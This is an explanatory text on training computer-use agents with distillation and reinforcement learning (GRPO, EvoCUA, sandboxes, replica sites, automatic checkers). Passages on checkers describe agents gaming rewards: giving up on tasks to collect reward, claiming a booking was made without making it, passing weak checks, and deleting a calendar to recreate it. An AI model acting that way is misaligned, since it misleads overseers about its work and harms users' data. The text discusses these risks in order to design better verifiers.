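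Clicks also make distillation harder. A student may write a long thought followed by only a few tokens for the click, and *MAGA* (2026) argues that treating all the tokens alike gives the action too little weight. It therefore directs the training signal at the parts of the action that the student got wrong. Because small students often produce wrong coordinates or malformed commands, *LiteGUI* (2026) shows the teacher one correct action, chosen from those that people have confirmed as valid because it is closest to the student's own attempt.

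### When the teacher is the limit

All these methods need a teacher that is available throughout training. For a 50-step booking, DAgger requires up to 50 answers from the teacher, including for steps the student carries out. Developers also have to run the software again in every round, which training on a fixed dataset doesn't require. Because a half-trained student controls the mouse, tasks with irreversible steps need a sandbox.

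The teacher must also be able to recover from situations it would never have created. Lauffer and colleagues' 32B student succeeded in 36% of runs alone and 62.3% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet took over partway. More than a third of the shared runs still failed, on problems drawn from Claude's own earlier runs. A record full of the student's errors might also make the teacher less reliable, as planted errors did for some models in Sinha and colleagues' adding test. Lauffer and colleagues didn't tell Claude that another model had taken the earlier turns.

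Even a teacher that always recovers from mistakes may set a poor example for a weaker student. Ross and Bagnell imagine an expert driver who takes a short road along a cliff instead of a longer, safe road to the same place. A student trained on the expert's choices, or on how well the expert would do after each choice, also learns to take the cliff road, even if it can drive only the safe one.

Computer use has its own shortcuts, such as the complicated web addresses that FaraGen1.5 barred its solver from using. A small student that can't write such addresses could learn to use the filter menus instead if it were rewarded for finishing a booking.

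## Reinforcement learning from task outcomes, step by step

An agent can learn from the results of its own attempts, without a teacher. In RL, the training software uses those results to update the model's parameters.

### One update

For the Lisbon booking, one round of training could go like this:

1. Developers start eight copies of a replica booking site and load the same database into each.
2. The current model attempts the booking once in each copy.
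3. The verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0.
4. The training software compares each reward with the average of the eight. The difference, usually rescaled, is the attempt's *advantage*.
5. The software adjusts the model's parameters so that actions from attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and actions from attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

The updated model then makes the next set of attempts. A real update covers many tasks at once, and a training run repeats the cycle hundreds of times. *Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, 2026) describes a large computer-use agent whose final RL run lasted 1,000 updates. Its score on held-out tasks rose from 0.734 to 0.770 after 800 updates, then slipped to 0.762 by the end. The developers kept the highest-scoring version, so 0.770 may slightly overstate its performance.

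### The policy gradient

The goal of RL is to maximise the average reward, but the reward comes from a booking site and a verifier, so developers have no formula for how it changes with each of the model's parameters. The *policy gradient* avoids this problem by changing the probability of each trajectory while treating its reward as fixed.

Let P_θ(τ) be the probability that a model with parameters θ produces trajectory τ. The average reward is:

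J(θ) = Σ_τ P_θ(τ) · R(τ)

Only the probabilities depend on θ. Write ∇ for the rate of change with respect to θ. The rate of change of a logarithm is ∇log P = ∇P / P, so ∇P can be replaced by P · ∇log P:

∇J(θ) = Σ_τ P_θ(τ) · R(τ) · ∇log P_θ(τ) = E[R(τ) · ∇log P_θ(τ)]

The right-hand side is an average over trajectories that the model itself produces, so developers can estimate it by running the model and averaging the results.

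The probability of a trajectory is a product. Some of its factors are the probabilities of the model's actions, and the others are the probabilities of the software's responses. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the software's part drops out because it doesn't depend on θ:

∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) · Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | cₜ)]

Here aₜ is what the model wrote at step t, including its thought, and cₜ is the input it had at that point. The training software needs only the actions, the inputs and the final reward, so it doesn't require any information about how the booking site works.

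### The link to supervised fine-tuning

Suppose the model makes N attempts and each reward is 1 or 0. The failed attempts disappear from the estimate, which leaves:

∇J(θ) ≈ (1/N) · Σ over successful attempts of Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | cₜ)

Supervised fine-tuning lowers −log π_θ for every recorded thought and action, so its update has this form. If the reward is 0 or 1 and nothing is subtracted from it, a policy-gradient update is therefore the same as a supervised fine-tuning step on the agent's own successes.

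The equivalence lasts for one update. RL then discards the old attempts and collects new ones from the changed model, whereas supervised fine-tuning keeps using the same data. Some developers use an intermediate method called *rejection sampling fine-tuning*, in which the model makes a large batch of attempts, trains on the successes, and repeats the process a few times. *EvoCUA* (2026), which describes a family of desktop agents, reports three rounds of this with the 72-billion-parameter OpenCUA model. The gain over the starting model was 2.6 points after training on 20,000 samples, 6.8 points after 226,000 more, and 8.1 points when the original model was trained on a million samples from all the rounds. The returns diminished quickly, which the developers attribute partly to noise and to samples that no longer matched the model's own behaviour.

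A model that learns from its own successes also doesn't have to copy the teacher's wording. *PRO-CUA* (2026) points out that supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations trains a model to reproduce the reference reasoning, while RL can reinforce any reasoning that leads to a rewarded action.

### What failed attempts add

To learn from failures, developers subtract a *baseline* b, usually the average reward on the task:

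∇J(θ) = E[(R(τ) − b) · Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | cₜ)]

If the model succeeds a quarter of the time and b is 0.25, a success has a weight of +0.75 and a failure −0.25. Training now makes the actions in failed attempts less likely.

The baseline doesn't change the gradient on average. The term it adds is b · E[∇log P_θ(τ)], which equals b · Σ_τ ∇P_θ(τ). This is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. Raising the probability of successful actions already lowers the probability of everything else, so with unlimited attempts, the failures would add nothing.

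Using a baseline makes the gradient estimate from only eight attempts less noisy. Suppose the model makes a single choice between sorting the hotels by price, which it does 25% of the time and which always succeeds, and scrolling, which it does 75% of the time and which always fails. Without a baseline, only the successful attempts affect the update. A baseline of 0.25 lets every attempt affect it and cuts the variance of the estimate by more than half.

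Failures can also show where an attempt went wrong. After rejection sampling fine-tuning had added 3.1 points to a 32-billion-parameter model's score, *EvoCUA* compared failed attempts with successful ones and looked for the first step where they took different actions in equivalent situations. It then trained the model to prefer the right action at that step and, at the next step, to prefer stopping to reflect over carrying on blindly. This added another 3.2 points. The method learns from pairs of better and worse actions in recorded attempts, so it isn't the policy gradient described above, but the similar gains suggest that failures were about as useful as successes in this project.

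### GRPO

The best baseline for a booking is roughly the model's average reward on that booking. Older methods train a second neural network to predict it. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, dispenses with the second network and uses the average of a group of attempts at the same task. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives the formula as:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

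Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i, μ is the group's mean reward, and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards. If two of eight attempts succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
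|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Some implementations use a slightly different standard deviation, which gives +1.62 for each success and −0.54 for each failure when two attempts succeed. Either way, a rare success strongly affects the model, as does a rare failure on a task it usually completes.

As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, dividing by σ has the side effect of giving extra weight to tasks whose results vary little. Measured by the sum of absolute advantages, a group with one success has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group, compared with 44% without the division. GRPO therefore gives more weight to very hard and very easy tasks than the plain policy gradient does.

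Attempts take a lot of time and compute, so developers often make several small updates from the same batch. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that produced the data. GRPO corrects for this with the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and *clips* this ratio to keep the model from moving too far. Suppose the model gave a click on "next month" a probability of 0.30 when it made the attempt, and the clipping limit is 20%. If the attempt succeeded, the batch stops pushing that probability up once it reaches 0.36. If the attempt failed, the batch stops pushing it down at 0.24. Many versions also penalize the model for moving too far from a reference model, usually the one that RL started from.

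### Why RL usually starts from a fine-tuned model

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model. This happens 85% of the time at a 2% pass rate, but only 17% of the time at a 20% pass rate.

If a model's pass rate is 2%, developers who run eight attempts at each of 100 bookings will get a training signal from about 15 of the bookings. If they first fine-tune the model on demonstrations and raise its pass rate to 20%, the same number of attempts will give a signal from about 83. Without fine-tuning, running 64 attempts per booking would give a signal from only about 73, and would take eight times as many attempts. The lack of signal at low pass rates probably explains much of GRPO's poor performance in Li and colleagues' comparison on coding agents.

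*EvoCUA* began by fine-tuning on only about 1,000 demonstrations, enough to teach the model the available actions and a pattern of reasoning. The paper reports that heavier fine-tuning often gave better scores at that stage but made the model harder to improve later. One possible reason is that a heavily fine-tuned model makes very similar attempts, so there are fewer differences between them to learn from.

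Tasks can also be too easy. At a 98% pass rate, only 15% of groups contain a failure, and the rest again have no effect. The most useful tasks are those the model sometimes completes, and these change as it improves. A booking task that starts at a 20% pass rate is useful at first, but most attempts at it are wasted once the rate reaches 98%.

Developers therefore schedule the difficulty of tasks, which is called a *curriculum*. Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *STEP*, criticise GRPO-based methods for attempting every task equally often regardless of difficulty, and instead sample tasks according to their success rates. Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning of Computer-Use Agents*, generate new tasks after each round of training, using the agent's experience of the software and feedback from that round.

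### One reward for dozens of steps

A failed booking may contain 30 sensible actions and one wrong date. Working out which actions caused the failure is the *credit assignment* problem. GRPO doesn't address this problem within a single attempt. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) explains that methods of this kind assign one number to a whole trajectory and apply it equally to every turn.

This works better than it may seem because the comparison across attempts does some of the sorting. Take the group with two successes and six failures, and suppose that every step counts equally:

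- All eight attempts begin by typing "Lisbon". The total push on that action is 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding.
- Four of the failed attempts open May instead of March. The total push on that click is 4 × −0.58, or about −2.3.
- One success and one failure check the dates before reserving. The push on checking is 1.73 − 0.58, or about +1.15.
- One failed attempt correctly closes a pop-up that appeared in no other attempt. The push on that action is −0.58, although it was right.

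Chen and colleagues object that training penalises correct intermediate actions in failed trajectories, as in the last result. These errors tend to cancel out over many groups, but a 50-step task can contain far more of them than a five-step task, and each group takes longer to collect.

A more precise method would compare actions taken in the same situation. The group average is a sound baseline for the first action because all eight attempts start from the same screen. *Back to the Definition* (2026) points out that this stops being true from the second step, when the attempts have reached different states. An attempt that has already opened the right hotel is more likely to succeed than one that is stuck in the calendar, so their average isn't a fair baseline for either.

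Some methods therefore group individual steps by their context and compare only those that match. But a step with no match gets no training signal, and neither does one whose matches all led to the same return, as *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. This could be a serious limitation for screen-operating agents. Few of their steps may have an exact match, because two screenshots of the same page can differ in scroll position, open menus or typed text.

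Developers can also supply feedback on individual steps. *ComputerSD* (2026) adds token-level feedback, derived from guidance given while the agent works, to the final reward. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 39.8% of the 369 OSWorld-Verified tasks, 1.9 points (about seven tasks) more than with GRPO on outcomes alone. Better credit assignment may well help, but a single reward is enough to train a strong agent when there is plenty of data. *Qwen-CUA* gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage, and its model scored 86.2% on the same test.

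### Long failures and short successes

Failed attempts can be much longer than successful ones, because a stuck agent may continue until it runs out of steps. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts at the same household task in ALFWorld, one that succeeded in 14 turns and one that failed after 50. When the training software split both attempts into separate turns, the failed one made up 78.1% of the turns and 79.5% of the tokens.

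This affects training in two places. If the software averages the reward over turns, it gets 14/64, or 0.22, although half of the attempts succeeded. If it then averages the update over tokens, the failure counts almost four times as much as the success.

Zhang and colleagues corrected both by counting each attempt once in the average and weighting all attempts equally in the update. The success rate on ALFWorld rose from 73.4% to 82.8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 74.2% to 81.2% for one with 3 billion. These figures come from single training runs, though the correction also did better in a further test of the larger model with two random seeds.

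Correcting only the average made both models much worse, and the smaller one fell to 38.3%. This is probably because the first error had been offsetting the second. In the example, a mean of 0.22 gives the success +0.78 on each of its 14 turns and the failure −0.22 on each of its 50, for totals of about +11 and −11. With the correct mean of 0.5, the totals are +7 and −25, so training mostly makes actions less likely.

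The correction matters less when successes and failures are similar in length. On WebShop, the simulated online shop, the correction raised the smaller model's final success rate by about five points and lowered the larger model's by about eight. Neither test uses screenshots, but computer-use agents that click around until they reach a step limit should resemble the agents in the ALFWorld test.

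### Screenshots that have dropped out of the input

When a language model solves a maths problem, its whole solution stays in its context, so developers can train on it as one continuous text. EvoCUA, like Fara-7B, receives only the most recent screenshots and a text record of earlier steps.

*EvoCUA* splits each attempt into steps and trains the model on each step with the input the model had at the time. If it used only the input from step 50 of a booking, the screenshot from step 12 would be gone, and the model could not learn from that input why the click at step 12 was right or wrong. Splitting the attempt means the model trains on the same kind of input it sees in use, but it turns a 50-step booking into 50 training samples. *EvoCUA* reports that this makes training much more expensive and suggests that training on a few important steps might work almost as well.

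*Qwen-CUA* uses fewer training samples. Its agent keeps up to 20 screenshots, and when it exceeds that limit, it replaces the oldest ten with a short placeholder text. For the next ten steps it only adds new screenshots, so those steps can share one training sample. A 50-step booking needs about four samples instead of 50. Each sample gets the final reward, so actions late in a long task still receive a training signal.

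### Slow software and stale data

A language model can write eight answers to a maths problem as fast as the processors allow, but a booking agent also has to wait for pages to load and menus to open. If each step takes ten seconds, a 14-step success finishes in under two and a half minutes, while a 50-step failure takes more than eight. If the update has to wait for every attempt in the group, expensive processors sit idle while the longest ones finish.

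In an *asynchronous* set-up, the agent keeps making attempts while the model trains. This keeps the processors busy, but the data become stale. A long booking task might begin under one version of the model and reach the trainer several updates later, when the model would no longer act the same way. Failed attempts tend to take longer, so their data are likely to be staler.

The ratio in GRPO compensates for small differences between versions of the model. If a successful click had a probability of 0.30 when the agent made it and has one of 0.45 now, the ratio is 1.5. With a clipping limit of 20%, that click no longer affects the update because its ratio is above 1.2. Clipping protects the model from some stale data, but it wastes the part of the attempt it discards. Qwen-CUA's training method replaces the sharp limit with a gradual one, which reduces a token's influence as the ratio moves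 away from 1. The reduction is faster for negative advantages, and Qwen-CUA's developers found this asymmetry important for long trajectories.

*EvoCUA* calls for fresh data when training in repeated rounds. It hypothesizes that data from other versions of the model pushes the model in directions that are very hard to reverse, which is consistent with the diminishing returns it reports as old samples accumulated.

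### Loss of variety

RL learns from differences between attempts, but it tends to reduce them. Each success makes the actions that led to it more likely, the model then tries them more often, and they collect further rewards. Other actions may disappear before the model has tried them enough to find out when they work. Researchers call this *entropy collapse*, after the usual measure of variety in a set of probabilities:

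H = −Σₐ π(a | c) · log₂ π(a | c)

If the agent sorts the hotels by price 60% of the time and scrolls 40% of the time, the entropy of that choice is 0.97 bits. If training changes this to 99% and 1%, the entropy falls to 0.08 bits. Suppose the sort menu is missing on some bookings and only scrolling works. With the original probabilities, 98% of groups of eight attempts would include one that scrolls at that point, but after the change only 8% would. In the other 92%, every attempt would fail, so GRPO would have nothing to reinforce.

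Training should make the agent's actions somewhat less varied, since a reliable agent should nearly always press the right button. This is harmful if it happens before the agent has found a better method, or if the agent needs an alternative for unusual cases. A rising average score can hide the problem, because the agent may be improving on tasks it could already do while losing its occasional successes on others.

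Clipping can worsen the loss of variety. With a limit of 20%, one batch can raise an action's probability from 60% to 72%, but a rare action's only from 1% to 1.2%. Some methods therefore set separate upper and lower limits, so that the probability of rare actions can rise faster. The penalty for moving away from the reference model also helps to preserve variety. *ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) alternates RL with supervised fine-tuning to counter entropy collapse. *OS-Helix* (2026) lists this remedy among several ways of adapting RL to computer use.

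### EvoCUA-1.5

*EvoCUA-1.5* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) addresses most of these difficulties in one system. The first EvoCUA learned mainly from stored attempts, through rejection sampling fine-tuning and pairs of better and worse actions. Its developers tried online RL only in a small test. EvoCUA-1.5, released in July 2026, makes online RL central. The agent acts in sandboxes and learns from whether it completed each task.

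**The objective.** The system uses Step-Level Policy Optimization (STEPO), which the first EvoCUA paper introduced. STEPO calculates each attempt's advantage as GRPO does, cuts the attempt into steps, and divides the advantage by their number:

Aᵢ,ₜ = Aᵢ / Tᵢ

In a group with two 14-step successes and six 50-step failures, if every step received its attempt's full advantage, the upward pushes would total 2 × 14 × 1.73, or about 48, and the downward pushes 6 × 50 × 0.58, or about 173. When each attempt's advantage is divided by its number of steps, each side totals about 3.5. Huang and colleagues describe this as preserving the balance between trajectories when they are cut into steps.

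Dividing the advantage by the number of steps departs from the policy gradient, which gives every step the full advantage. A success in 14 steps reinforces each action twice as strongly as a success in 28, so training favours shorter solutions. The division also penalises each action in a ten-step failure five times as strongly as in a 50-step failure. The first EvoCUA paper presents both effects as benefits, because the agent wastes fewer steps when it can do a task and explores for longer when it can't. The second effect could also encourage an agent to keep clicking when it should stop and ask for help.

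**Filtering.** Developers automatically generate the training tasks, each with a way to check the result. Huang and colleagues filter these tasks using the current policy and calibrate them by pass rate. Judging from the group arithmetic, this should avoid many attempts at bookings that always fail or always succeed.

**Curriculum.** The *Dynamic Tri-Adaptive Curriculum* combines three kinds of material, including tasks within the agent's current reach, which are the most directly useful, and replayed successes on difficult tasks. At a 2% pass rate, the agent succeeds about once in 50 attempts. Without replay, it would train on that success once and then probably go through several groups of attempts with no success. If a stored success replaced one attempt in a group of eight failures, it would have an advantage of +2.65. The drawback is that the replayed attempt is somewhat stale, because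 an older version of the model produced it.

The curriculum also includes a controlled number of impossible tasks, which the agent should report can't be done. An agent that never encountered such tasks might invent a result. But if a fifth of all tasks were impossible, an agent could earn a reward on that fifth by giving up immediately every time. The first EvoCUA paper had already reported that the decision to stop was unusually sensitive to the mix of training examples. The model quickly learned to recognise failure, but too many examples of declaring success made it stop too early, and too few kept it from stopping at all.

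**Asynchronous pipeline.** Attempts and training run at the same time. The system limits how stale the data can get and processes groups in small batches, presumably so that the trainer doesn't wait for many attempts to finish.

EvoCUA-1.5 completed 63.2% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, more than other open models of similar size (32 to 35 billion parameters). Huang and colleagues report that these components made training more stable and improved the agent's performance. The earlier EvoCUA-32B scored 56.7%, but the 6.5-point gain can't be attributed to online RL alone, because the task filtering and the curriculum also changed.

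The first EvoCUA paper compares STEPO directly with a version of GRPO that used only the input from the final step. The developers trained OpenCUA-32B with each method and scored each resulting model 16 times. STEPO did significantly better. However, that version of GRPO received no training signal from the intermediate steps, so the comparison mostly shows the value of training on every step. Zhang and colleagues' results on ALFWorld are better evidence for balancing long and short attempts. When they gave each attempt equal weight in the update and changed nothing else, success rose by about three points at both model sizes.

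Other agents have since passed EvoCUA-1.5's score by a wide margin. Qwen-CUA, which scored 86.2%, is a far larger model, with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active at a time. But size isn't the only explanation. In November, *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 80.2% for a 27-billion-parameter model. Yu, Li and colleagues concentrated on the supply of training tasks. They extracted workflows from instructional videos, recombined them into new tasks that software could check, and used the model's current weaknesses to decide what to collect next.

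## Building sandboxes and checking success automatically

Training an agent on its own attempts takes many thousands of runs in working software. Each run needs a starting state, software that responds to the agent, a check on the result and a way to reset the software. For the Lisbon booking, the starting state is a database with at least one suitable room free on 12 and 13 March. The software must show that room in a search and record a reservation when the agent presses "Reserve". The check determines whether the agent booked a suitable room for the right dates, and the reset removes the reservation before the next attempt.

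A task's instruction, starting database and success check have to fit together. Suppose the task is to book a room under €120 in a particular city. If every room under €120 is already full in the starting database, all attempts fail and RL has nothing to reinforce. If the check accepts any new reservation, training rewards bookings in the wrong city. RL uses thousands of tasks, and *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an expert needs hours to build a single one by hand.

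### Virtual machines, replicas and simulators

A virtual machine is a complete computer, with its own operating system, that runs as a program on another computer. It lets the agent use real software, such as LibreOffice or Chrome, with all its quirks. Wang and colleagues kept 2,000 virtual machines running for their RL experiments and restored a saved snapshot before each attempt. Their largest training run used 512 graphics processors for about five days, and most of the computation went to the agent's attempts rather than to updating the model.

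A replica website is lighter because its developers write only the features that the tasks need. The replicas in *CUA-GYM* have no login, payment processing or connection to outside services, and half of them contain fewer than about 5,700 lines of code. One server can handle many attempts at once because each attempt has a session number and its own data. However, the agent gets no practice in dealing with slow connections, rate limits or rare server failures, because it never encounters them.

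A learned simulator replaces the software itself with a model that predicts what the agent will see after each action. This can take few resources, but the simulator reproduces only the behaviour it learned in training. For example, it might show a confirmation page for a room that another guest had already reserved. In *CUA-Sandbox*, Yan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue that the hidden state and side effects of real software matter over long tasks, and that simulators tend to miss them.

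Yan and colleagues measured how much of the cost of using real software comes from running a separate copy for every attempt. They did not compare replicas or simulators with virtual machines.

### Sharing one running program

The usual approach gives each attempt its own copy of the software in Docker, a system that runs programs in isolated containers. Eight attempts at a booking require eight web servers and eight databases, although the software is identical and only the reservations differ. CUA-Sandbox runs one server for all eight. It keeps separate database changes, a login session, a cache and a browser profile for each attempt, and directs every click to the right set, so a room reserved in one attempt is still free in the other seven.

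The table shows the cost of running eight environments at once. WebArena tests agents on self-hosted copies of websites, such as an online shop.

| | WebArena, Docker | WebArena, shared | OSWorld, Docker | OSWorld, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 68.9 s | 25.7 s | 20.8 s | 5.8 s |
| Whole batch | 69.2 s | 31.1 s | 27.5 s | 8.9 s |
| Memory per environment | 2,103 MiB | 464 MiB | 2,654 MiB | 837 MiB |
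| Extra storage per environment | 6,757 MiB | 13 MiB | 63 MiB | 29 MiB |

Most of the storage saving comes from *copy-on-write*, which stores only the data that an attempt changes. Without it, creating an environment from a 3.6 GB shop database took 5.5 seconds instead of 0.07, and each operation added 3.67 GiB of data instead of 0.11 MiB.

The time savings would be smaller in real training. Preparation took up almost all of the time in WebArena's Docker batch, so the test mostly measured how fast the software started. In a 50-step booking at ten seconds a step, saving 38 seconds would cut the total time by about 7%. The memory savings, however, last for the whole attempt. Yan and colleagues trained a small model with 128 environments per update. At the WebArena rates, they would need about 263 GiB of memory with Docker and 58 GiB with sharing, although the researchers measured only up to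 16 environments at once.

The paper's headline results are larger, with a 6.2-fold increase in throughput and a 9.2-fold cut in memory. They come from VisualWebArena, a related test that requires agents to interpret images. But the measurements for that test in an appendix table work out at about a 4.3-fold increase in throughput and a 1.7-fold cut in memory. The figures for WebArena and OSWorld are consistent throughout the paper.

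Attempts that share a server could interfere with each other. A delayed click from an old attempt might add a reservation to the next one, which would then be rewarded by mistake. CUA-Sandbox therefore blocks new actions and waits for unfinished ones before it resets an environment. In 100 stress tests, no action ran on a mixture of old and new data. When the researchers removed the waiting step, actions ran on mixed data in all 100 tests.

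Agents performed at least as well with CUA-Sandbox's shared software as with Docker. On OSWorld, RL raised the small model's score by 3.88 points with CUA-Sandbox and 3.87 with Docker. Four other models, tested without further training, scored higher with CUA-Sandbox. One of them scored 34.4% on OSWorld, compared with 24.4% with Docker. Sharing a server shouldn't make an agent more capable, but the Docker environments may have broken down more often, and Yan and colleagues counted unresolved software errors as failures.

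### Six replica websites for Fara1.5

Awadallah and colleagues built six websites to train Fara1.5 on tasks it could not safely practise on the public web. The sites cover email, calendars, media streaming, machine-learning experiments, marketplaces and scheduling.

To build a replica of a website, people carry out tasks on the real site while software records what they do. A coding agent, GitHub Copilot, turns the recordings into a specification and writes the pages, the server, the database and a program that fills the database with sample data. The first version usually has faults, such as buttons that do nothing. People review it, the coding agent makes corrections, and after three to five rounds the replica behaves like the site in the recordings.

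The sample data need as much care as the interface. The email site contains the inbox of an employee at a small IT firm, with recurring colleagues, project threads and calendar invitations that are consistent with one another. A task such as "reply to whoever moved Thursday's meeting" makes sense only if the messages and the calendar match.

Another language model then proposes tasks. It can query the database and browse the site to check that the email or room in a task exists. It also records what counts as a correct result before any agent attempts the task.

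### Comparing the database before and after

Many tasks change something on the site. For these, software saves a copy of the database before the run and another afterwards, then lists every row that differs. After a successful Lisbon booking, the list might contain a single new reservation:

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Room | – | 87 |
| Arrival | – | 12 March |
| Departure | – | 14 March |
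| Guests | – | 2 |
| Total price | – | €220 |

A language model compares this list of changes with the task and accepts the run only if the site changed as intended and in no other way. If the agent had also cancelled an earlier reservation, the list would include the missing row, and the run should fail. If the agent claimed to have booked the room without pressing "Reserve", the list would be empty.

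Some tasks only ask for information, such as the price of the cheapest room. These tasks don't change the database, so the check compares the agent's answer with one prepared in advance.

The language model that compares database changes can still make mistakes. Awadallah and colleagues report that it makes fewer than the judge they use on live websites, but they don't give error rates for either. They prefer a replica whenever a task can run on one.

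Fara1.5-9B completed 71.8% of new tasks on the six sites, compared with 79.4% for its teacher, the GPT-5.4 solver. Fara-7B, which was trained only on the open web, completed 18.8%. Unfamiliar websites probably explain only part of that gap, since Fara-7B had also learned to stop before irreversible actions, which some of these tasks require. Fara1.5-9B was furthest behind its teacher on the marketplace site, scoring 56% to its teacher's 75%.

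### From replicas to real websites

To test whether high scores on a replica carry over to the real site, Awadallah and colleagues built four more replicas, modelled on sites from WebVoyager: Allrecipes, Apple, GitHub and the AI-model site Hugging Face. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on successful runs in the replicas and tested it on the real websites. The baseline was the same model trained only on a small amount of data from unrelated sites.

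| Real website | Baseline | With replica training |
|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% |
| Combined | 73.4% | 83.4% |

The model improved on all four real sites, even though they had advertisements, delays and layouts that the replicas lacked. But it had also trained on more data than the baseline, and extra practice on any website might have helped. Comparing it with a model trained on the same amount of additional data from unrelated replicas would show how much of the ten-point gain came from copying these sites.

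The test used supervised fine-tuning, so it shows that sandboxes are useful for imitation as well as RL. It doesn't show whether RL in a replica would transfer equally well. In this test the teacher chose the actions, but an agent trained with RL could learn to rely on features that exist only in the replica.

### Separating the task from its checker

Several rounds of human review are manageable for six websites, but producing thousands of tasks requires more automation. Wang and colleagues produced 32,112 tasks with checkers across 110 environments (16 desktop applications and 94 replica websites). Coding agents wrote the websites, the tasks' starting states and the checkers.

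If one agent writes both the solution and the checker, the checker may simply look for traces of that particular solution. For example, it might require the exact file that the solution produced, and then reject a correct file made another way. Wang and colleagues therefore split the work between two agents. For a spreadsheet task, it proceeds like this:

1. One agent writes a program that creates the starting spreadsheet and another that creates the finished one. Each runs on its own virtual machine.
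2. A second agent reads the task and can inspect both results, but it has no access to the first agent's programs. It writes a checker that scores a spreadsheet from 0 to 1.
3. Both setup programs must run without errors. The checker must give 0 to the starting spreadsheet and 1 to the finished one, and must not contain any shortcut on a list of forbidden ones.
4. If anything fails, the agents try again, up to a limit of five rounds.

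The forbidden shortcuts indicate how an automatically written checker can go wrong. A checker is not allowed to award points just because a file exists, return a passing score without examining anything, or label something correct in a comment without code to test it.

Checkers can also fail because of the tools they use. *CUA-GYM* lists problems that came up during development, including several with a software library for reading spreadsheets. When a checker uses this library to read a cell with a formula, it normally gets the text of the formula, not the result. A checker that tests for a total of 500 would therefore reject a correct spreadsheet. The agents receive these lists before they write new checkers.

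Testing a checker only on the start and finish of a task can miss many errors. Suppose the checker for the Lisbon booking tests only whether there is a new reservation. It passes because it gives 0 before the booking and 1 after the correct one, but it would also give 1 to a booking in Porto. Wang and colleagues therefore had several language models review each task, and then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt it. A visual model judged the final screenshot of each attempt, and the researchers sent a checker back for revision if its scores differed too much from the visual model's.

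The review by language models removed about 3,100 tasks and the trial attempts removed another 1,278, together about 12% of the tasks that had passed the two-agent process. The reasons included ambiguous instructions, tasks that were impossible or too easy, and faulty checkers. The paper doesn't give a separate count for faulty checkers.

### Scores after training

Wang and colleagues trained two open models on 10,858 of the tasks. They first fine-tuned each model on successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a variant of GRPO.

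| Model | OSWorld-Verified, original | OSWorld-Verified, trained | WebArena, original | WebArena, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 54.5% | 62.1% | 40.8% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 62.2% | 72.6% | 54.0% | 56.0% |

After fine-tuning alone, the smaller model scored about 53% on OSWorld-Verified, slightly below its original score, so its improvement came during RL. The paper doesn't report the larger model's score after fine-tuning alone, so that model's 10.4-point gain covers both stages. Wang and colleagues ran each of their largest experiments only once. Qwen-CUA, which has as many parameters as the larger model, has since scored much higher.

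The checkers give partial credit, which can help RL on hard tasks. In one example, the agent must copy expenses from a PDF into a spreadsheet, verify the currency conversions, highlight discrepancies, and add a summary and a pie chart. An agent that does everything except the chart earns 0.85. Even if every attempt in a group leaves something unfinished, the scores can differ, so GRPO can still learn from them.

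### What a state check can miss

A check on the software's state is consistent and hard to pass with a confident wrong answer, but it tests only what its author thought to include. Two of the checkers printed in *CUA-GYM* have such gaps.

One task asks for a spreadsheet formula that uses the function TEXT to pad employee numbers with zeros, so that 42 becomes 00042. The checker looks for the characters "00000" in the formula. An agent that instead wrote TEXT(A2, REPT("0", 5)) would get the same result but score 0.3 out of 1.

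Another task is to create a presentation about a poll of 28 customers and 12 internal voters. The check on the methodology slide looks for the numbers 28 and 12 and a word such as "voting", so it would also accept a slide that swapped the two groups.

A final state also can't show how the agent got there, a limitation Wang and colleagues acknowledge. An agent might delete a whole calendar and recreate it with the requested change, and the result could look identical to a careful edit. On a real account, the deletion might send a cancellation to every guest.

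### Judging from the screen

A model judge can assess runs in software whose internal data developers can't read, and it needs no separate program for each task. It can also detect visible faults that a state check misses, such as missing labels on a chart. But it makes more mistakes than a state check. The judges that filtered Fara-7B's demonstrations accepted 16.7% of failed runs and rejected 18.4% of successful ones.

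Errors like these don't necessarily send RL in the wrong direction. Let f be the share of failed attempts that the judge accepts, m the share of successful attempts that it rejects, and p the agent's true success rate. Its average reward is:

E[R] = p · (1 − m) + (1 − p) · f = f + (1 − f − m) · p

With the Fara-7B error rates, 1 − f − m is about 0.65, so raising the agent's success rate from 20% to 30% raises its average reward by 6.5 percentage points instead of 10. The signal is weaker and noisier, but better agents still receive higher rewards on average.

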